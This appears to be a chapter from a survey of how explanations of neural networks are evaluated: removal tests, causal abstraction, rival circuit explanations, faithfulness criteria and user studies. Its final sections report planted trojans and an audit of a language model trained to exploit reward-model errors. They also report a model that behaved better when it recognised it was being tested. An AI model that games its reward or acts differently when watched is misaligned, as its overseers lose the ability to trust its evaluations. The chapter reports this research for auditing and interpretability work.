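A network retrained on ImageNet pictures with 90% of their pixels removed at random still recognised about 64% of such pictures, compared with about 77% for intact ones. So most of the accuracy lost in a test without retraining can come from the unfamiliar look of the images. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better under ROAR than choosing pixels at random. Averaging the scores over noisy copies of the picture did not help, but squaring them before averaging did.

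But Fisher and colleagues' objection to retraining also applies to ROAR, because ROAR tests a new network. If x₁ and x₂ are both copies of the target and the original network is f = x₁, a network retrained without x₁ will use x₂ and lose no accuracy. ROAR will then rate the true explanation, "only x₁ matters", as worthless. The new network can also learn to recognise the class from the shape of the removed region, such as a bird-shaped hole if a method always removes the bird.

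ROAR is therefore better for finding which pixels carry information than for finding which ones a given network uses. Conditional importance would suit the lender's regulator better, because it keeps the original network.

Removal tests of circuits depend on similar choices. For example, when Drori tested circuits in sparse models, the unused units could be set either to zero or to their averages. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a finding by Miller and colleagues that the faithfulness scores of circuits are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant choices of this kind. It also cites a finding by Hsia and colleagues that two common removal scores can be inflated without changing the model's predictions or the explanations. More generally, someone who controls a network can make its explanation look harmless while its behaviour stays the same.

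### Changing a quantity inside the network

Unlike removal and randomisation, changing intermediate values can distinguish two programs that give the same outputs by different steps, such as the two that compute a² − b². Suppose a network computes a² − b², and one researcher thinks a certain unit stores a², while another thinks it stores a + b. They run the network on a = 5 and b = 2 and record the unit's activation. Then they run it on a = 3 and b = 1, but replace the unit's activation with the recorded one.

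| Hypothesis | Value carried over | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| The unit stores a² | 25 | 25 − 1 = 24 |
| The unit stores a + b | 7 | 7 × (3 − 1) = 14 |
| The output doesn't depend on the unit | None | 8, as without the swap |

Atticus Geiger and colleagues based a method called causal abstraction on such swaps. The researcher writes a simple algorithm and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching part. Researchers can rarely try every swap, so they sample pairs of inputs and report the share of swaps where the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. This share is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

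A high score is better evidence about mechanism than agreement on ordinary inputs. A variable may be spread across many units, so researchers often use an optimiser to find the best-matching directions in a layer. But Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that this search may find a "dormant" pathway, which affects the output when someone intervenes on it but plays no part in normal operation. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation can still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour.

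*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that any network can be matched to any algorithm, under mild assumptions, if there is no restriction on how the algorithm's variables may correspond to the network's activations. In one experiment, language models with random weights reached a perfect score. A researcher should therefore restrict the search, for instance to linear directions, and run the same search on a random network. If the random network scores as high, the match is not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

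### One network, thousands of explanations

More than one explanation could pass every swap. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations, using the example of XOR, a function whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

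A network with three hidden units shows how rival explanations arise. Its output counts as on when the final number is above 0.25.

| x₁, x₂ | Unit 1: x₁ + x₂ | Unit 2: x₁ + x₂ | Unit 3: max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (Unit 1 + unit 2)/2 − 2 × unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Unit 1 computes "x₁ or x₂" if we count any value above 0 as "on", and "x₁ and x₂" if we count only a value of 2 as "on". Unit 2 has the same two readings. One explanation is that unit 1 computes "or", units 2 and 3 compute "and", and the output is on when unit 1 is on and unit 3 is off. Another swaps the roles of units 1 and 2. Both explanations fit every row of the table. The network also still works if we delete either unit 1 or unit 2, so there are at least two smaller circuits.

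An intervention can rule out both explanations. For the input (0, 1), the first predicts that setting unit 1 to 0 will turn the output off. But the final number falls only to 0.5, so the output stays on. The second explanation fails in the same way for unit 2.

Méloux and colleagues used an XOR network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units, and applied three criteria:

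- *Circuit error:* 85 different circuits reproduced the network's outputs without a single error.
- *Consistency:* for each circuit, there were on average 535.8 ways to read its units as logic gates that fitted the activations at every step, or about 45,500 explanations in all.
- *Interchange intervention accuracy:* they tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network with a perfect score. Both algorithms had perfect matches.

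Interventions reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two to five units each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation.

One reply is that XOR has only four possible inputs, which gives few chances to refute an explanation. Some of the study's own results support this, since networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But the problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but say that someone would have to show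 why.

Another reply is that explanations needn't be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that refer to different quantities but make the same predictions. If an engineer only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that allows this will do. Those who want a unique explanation could prefer the simplest one, but in these experiments that still left more than one candidate. They could also adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including parts it would otherwise leave out.

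How much this matters depends on what the surviving explanations have in common. If they disagree about which unit computes "or" but all agree that the lender's network ignores postcode, the regulator has what she needs. An analyst should therefore look for rival explanations and report the conclusions that hold under all of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* takes a similar approach, varying seven choices in circuit analysis and tracing their effects through to a statement for a regulator. It concludes in its subtitle that circuit-level evidence "does not survive defensible analytic variation". *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate and analyses how much it varies.

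### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building a network whose workings they partly know. Yona and Greenfeld did this by making only one of two objects relevant, and Nicolson and colleagues did it with the artificial images in Elements. Researchers can also plant a flaw in a realistic network and see whether an explanation method reveals it.

To test methods for explaining image classifiers, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). Trojans are hidden rules that make a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. Each trigger was a small patch pasted onto the picture, a change in the style of the whole picture, or an ordinary object in the scene.

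They first tried 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a trigger. Someone looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't have such pictures, and even with them the methods often failed to point to the trigger. They then tested seven methods that generate pictures from the network, as feature visualisation does, and two new variants of the best one. These methods don't need an example of the trigger, so they are better suited to finding flaws that nobody has thought of. A 2024 competition used the same benchmark, and its entries set a new record for helping people recognise the trojans. The organisers still described reliable diagnosis as challenging.

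InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, is a set of small transformers trained so that a known circuit computes the output and the remaining parts don't affect it. Researchers can then measure how much of that circuit an interpretation method finds.

Success on planted flaws shows that a method can find flaws of that kind. Natural flaws may be subtler or spread over more of the network. A method may also do well on planted flaws just because its users know what sort of thing to look for. Researchers must also check that the network uses what they planted, which is doubtful for the red triangles in Elements. A good benchmark should include some networks without flaws, because a method that reports a trojan in every network would find all of the planted ones.

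### Predicting new outputs

A test that works for explanations in any vocabulary is whether they help someone predict what the network will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used it on the explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers. A second model saw a question and the first model's answer, then predicted the first model's answer to a similar question, both with and without the explanation. The score is

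(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error and scores 0.3. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

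Each of these explanations covers a single answer, but the same test can be used for global explanations, as in the study where people had to predict how a classifier would label huskies and wolves. A good score shows that the explanation contains information about the network's behaviour on the inputs tested, but the network may still not follow the steps described.

### When two criteria reverse the order

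Different tests often give conflicting results. Guided Backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' checks and did no better than chance under ROAR, but it beat the gradient when Binder and colleagues covered parts of pictures without retraining. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of describing retinal photographs by concepts. A model that outlines structures had higher surrogate fidelity (R² of 0.85), while a model that combines images and language was more faithful on blood vessels. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that no single metric suffices for all tasks and applications.

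Two criteria can conflict even when both are computed correctly. Suppose the lender's refusal score is 4 if an applicant has high debt, a past default or both, and rises by 3 if she has been in her job for under two years. An applicant with all three problems scores 7. One explanation of her refusal names only her debt, and another names only her short time in the job.

| Explanation | Score with only the named problem | Score without the named problem |
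|---|---|---|
| High debt | 4 | 7 |
| Short time in the job | 3 | 4 |

*Sufficiency* measures whether the named feature alone keeps the score high, and "high debt" does better on this test. "Short time in the job" does better on *comprehensiveness*, which measures whether removing the named feature lowers the score. Removing the debt does not change the score, because the past default still adds 4.

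Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace such reversals to three components of a criterion:

- *Comparisons* are the altered inputs on which the analyst runs the network. Sufficiency keeps only the named feature, and comprehensiveness removes it.
- The *assessment* determines which response counts in the explanation's favour. For sufficiency it is a high score, and for comprehensiveness a low one.
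- *Aggregation* combines the assessments into one number. If removing features in two different ways lowers the score by 5 and 0 for one explanation, and by 2 both times for another, the average favours the first and the minimum favours the second.

They rewrite eight published criteria in this form and give a four-feature example in which three criteria each reverse another's ranking. In their view, the criteria all require an explanation to be accurate but differ about what it means. "High debt" could mean that debt was enough for the score of 4, which is true of this applicant, or that her score depended on it, which is false. Neither criterion is wrong, and the analyst has to decide which claim matters for their purpose.

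The choice has practical consequences in the United States, where lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that picks the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 equally between the first two, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the first two would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, she would have no reason to check it from reading the notice.

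Ranking reasons by the effect of changing each one alone wouldn't always be better. In the first example, it would give no weight to debt or the past default, because either is enough to keep the score high. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how a notice should treat such combinations, but they argue for comparing the applicant with one who only just qualified.

Their analysis is limited to explanations of single outputs and to tests that change the input. Aggregation matters even more for a global explanation, because the test must also combine results from different inputs. A regulator concerned about small groups needs the result for the worst-affected group instead of an average.

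## What have global explanations helped people to do?

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still not help anyone. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied a case where the explanation's faithfulness was not in doubt, because participants saw the model's own workings.

### Pricing apartments

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Four groups had help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. For each apartment, people with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

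People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though copying the model would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

The model also had an obvious flaw. It added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was $700,000 higher than for the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the weights had enough information to spot this, yet their own estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who saw only the prediction.

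A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results. In a third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and this time those who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes as well as the others did. In a fourth, with 800 people, those who saw the weights again corrected mistakes less well, but the difference essentially disappeared when people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

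Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with information, so that they overlooked the odd layout. This fits the results for the eight-feature model, whose outputs people predicted least accurately when they could see its weights. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two weights are unlikely to overload anyone. Perhaps seeing the calculation also makes a price seem justified. Either way, asking people for their own estimate first seems an easy precaution.

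The participants were lay people using a linear model, so experts working with a neural network might behave differently. The results still matter for Rudin's case for readable models, because doctors who can check the rules of a readable decision tree may not notice when a rule doesn't suit a particular patient.

### Predicting a network's answers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a neural network's outputs. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted whether a network would classify a film review as positive in one task, and a person's income as above $50,000 in the other.

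Participants first studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. Then they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In a second test, they saw one input with its output and predicted the output for an altered version, with and without an explanation of the original. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so participants couldn't do well just by giving the correct answer.

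Most of the explanations were local, but the first test required a global understanding, because people had to work out from a few explained cases how the network treats others. Without explanations, they were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. Only two of the five methods brought a statistically significant gain:

- LIME's linear models raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9.
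- A method that compares each input with a typical example raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points, with a margin of almost 9.

Even these gains are uncertain. The study reports 20 comparisons, and about one would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The method based on typical examples is also a network in its own right, so its result supports designing networks to be readable more than explaining them after training. But the margins of error were 8 to 13 points throughout, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of five points from the other methods.

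Participants also rated how well the explanations showed the reasons for the network's behaviour, but these ratings didn't predict which explanations would help with altered inputs. A combination of several methods was among the highest rated but brought no clear improvement. Results were also uneven for CRAFT's concepts, which helped people predict the behaviour of a classifier of huskies and wolves but not one of foxes.

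### Data scientists and their plots

People with professional training can still trust a plot too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted incomes from US census data. Some used SHAP plots of a model made of decision trees, and the rest used the curves of an additive model. Neither model was a neural network, but analysts use the same SHAP plots for networks.

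The researchers built six common problems into the exercise and asked a question about each. They gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but participants noticed only about 2.5 problems on average.

| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| The model was trained on data from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| For 10% of high earners, the age had been replaced by 38 | 4 of 11 |
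| Two columns contained the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours had been grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |

An experienced analyst could recognise the first two without any plots. For the other four, which concern faults in the data, participants noticed 11 of a possible 44.

The false ages produced a visible spike at 38 in the plot of age against income. One participant who saw it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some said they trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

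Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw plots whose feature names had been rearranged to put the least important features at the top. These people had less confidence that the model was reasonable, so they had paid some attention to the content. But few voiced suspicion, and they were about as willing to deploy the model as people who saw the correct plots. About two-thirds of all respondents considered the model ready.

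People read the additive model's curves more accurately than the SHAP plots, and with less effort. This favours readable models, although the study compared only two software packages, which also drew their plots differently. Answering a survey for a $20 gift card is also very different from making a real decision, and people might be more careful if they were held responsible for the model's mistakes.

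### Finding a flaw without a hint

An engineer who checks a network before release usually doesn't know what might be wrong with it. Heatmaps exposed the horse tag, but the tag was visible in many of the photographs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations reveal a false cue that the user doesn't already suspect.

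Researchers trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees and recognise breeds of dog. To make some networks faulty, they used training pictures in which one class always came with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% of these pictures moved to the class associated with the cue, and as sound if fewer than 10% did so for every cue.

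An ideal heatmap would mark only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical to that ideal, heatmaps for faulty networks shown tagged hands scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. Heatmaps for sound networks still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so they partly marked the tag even when the network ignored it. No heatmap method reliably revealed the blur.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them among the concepts to test, and it didn't wrongly flag the sound networks. It did poorly on the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only other concepts, such as the medical ones, a statistical test could not distinguish the faulty network's scores from the sound network's. TCAV could therefore confirm that a network relied on a visible cue only if the researchers already suspected that cue.

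To simulate an engineer who doesn't know the cue, Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps of faulty and sound networks on pictures without a tag. For hands, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods, a weak similarity by the study's rule of thumb. They still conclude that the methods don't reveal the fault. This seems right in practice, because two sound networks might differ just as much, and an engineer rarely has a sound network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations of faulty and sound networks, and according to its subtitle, some methods may be effective. But a measurable difference helps only if the engineer would recognise it as a sign of a fault.

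The most practical evidence comes from a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Each person saw either one of three kinds of explanation for a dog classifier or only its predictions, and some were told about possible false cues. The explanations included SmoothGrad, which makes heatmaps by averaging gradients over noisy copies of a picture, and influence functions, which list the training pictures that most affected a prediction. Participants rated whether they would recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

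| Explanation | Sound, no hint | Faulty, no hint | Sound, with hint | Faulty, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The study's main findings are discouraging for all three kinds of explanation. No group clearly rejected the faulty classifier without a hint, and only the TCAV group did so with one, with a median of 2.

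The ratings are slightly more favourable to explanations than this suggests. Without a hint, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty classifier one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two equally. The hint lowered both TCAV ratings by a point, leaving the gap unchanged, so it may have made people more suspicious in general. Whole-number medians are too coarse to settle this. A cautious engineer might investigate further after a lukewarm rating, even if she can't yet say what is wrong.

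### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

People may hope to learn from a network that is better than they are at a task. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a separate search program uses both outputs to explore possible continuations.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. The concepts included simple ones, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and scores computed by Stockfish, a conventional chess program that contains many human ideas. They trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and training stage, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

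For many concepts, the probes were inaccurate until the network had trained for about 32,000 steps, and then they improved rapidly. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten of its 20 layers and then levelled off. Probes were much less accurate on the raw board or on a network with random weights, so the network had evidently learned to compute something related to these concepts.

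As AlphaZero became stronger, Stockfish's score for threats first became easier and then harder to predict from AlphaZero's activations. In the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score most overestimated White's advantage, White could always capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's activations apparently reflected the coming capture, while Stockfish's formula scored the board as it stood.

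Many chess players would ask whether a program that never saw a human game has anything like human ideas about chess. The study by McGrath and colleagues suggests that AlphaZero has quite a few. They acknowledge that the probes show correlation rather than causation, so AlphaZero may not use these concepts to choose its moves.

### Teaching grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues tested concepts that people already knew. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't know and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

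They began with positions where AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another. For each position, they looked for a direction v in a layer's activations that satisfied

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, with v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and the rejected line. The inequality needs a margin because otherwise v = 0 would satisfy it. Minimising the sum favours a v with few non-zero entries. For example, if one unit is consistently more active in the preferred line, v can point along that unit alone. Schut and colleagues also used the reverse inequality for plans that avoid something.

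They then filtered the directions in two ways:

- *Teachability:* they trained another AI system on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it improved at similar positions.
- *Novelty:* they compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games, and kept directions that contained information specific to AlphaZero's.

The remaining concepts are hard to name. In one example, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the idea roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it. They therefore taught the concepts by example. The grandmasters solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

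According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The average score rose from 24% to about 47%, but each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for the first three grandmasters and 16 for the fourth. If so, the gains amount to five, three, two and one extra puzzles solved. The player who started at zero gained the most, and some of that gain could be luck.

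It is even less clear what the grandmasters learned. AlphaZero's moves might have led them to expect surprising moves in general, or they might just have got used to the puzzles. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that didn't share a concept. If that group had improved as much, the extracted concepts would not have been responsible for the improvement. Finding enough world-class players for such a trial would be difficult. The study is a promising demonstration and one of the few cases where experts may have learned something new from directions inside a network.

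### Searching for a hidden objective

A language model can behave well in every test its developers think of and still have an aim they would object to. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted such an aim to see whether auditors could find it. They taught a language model about supposed errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others it had only learned about.

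Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three discovered the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find the objective.

The result shows that more access can help, but not how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams had the weights and the training data, which included documents that openly described the errors. An auditor could find a latent connected with those documents using a sparse autoencoder, or could search the documents directly. A fairer test would give some teams everything except tools for inspecting activations. Flaws that arise naturally might also leave less evidence in the data than planted ones.

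Developers have begun to use internal analysis in their own safety assessments. In the system card it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes said it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed internal directions associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising the test, although suppressing a direction can also have other effects. The evidence comes from the developer's experiments on its own model, and outside researchers would need access to the model's activations to repeat them.
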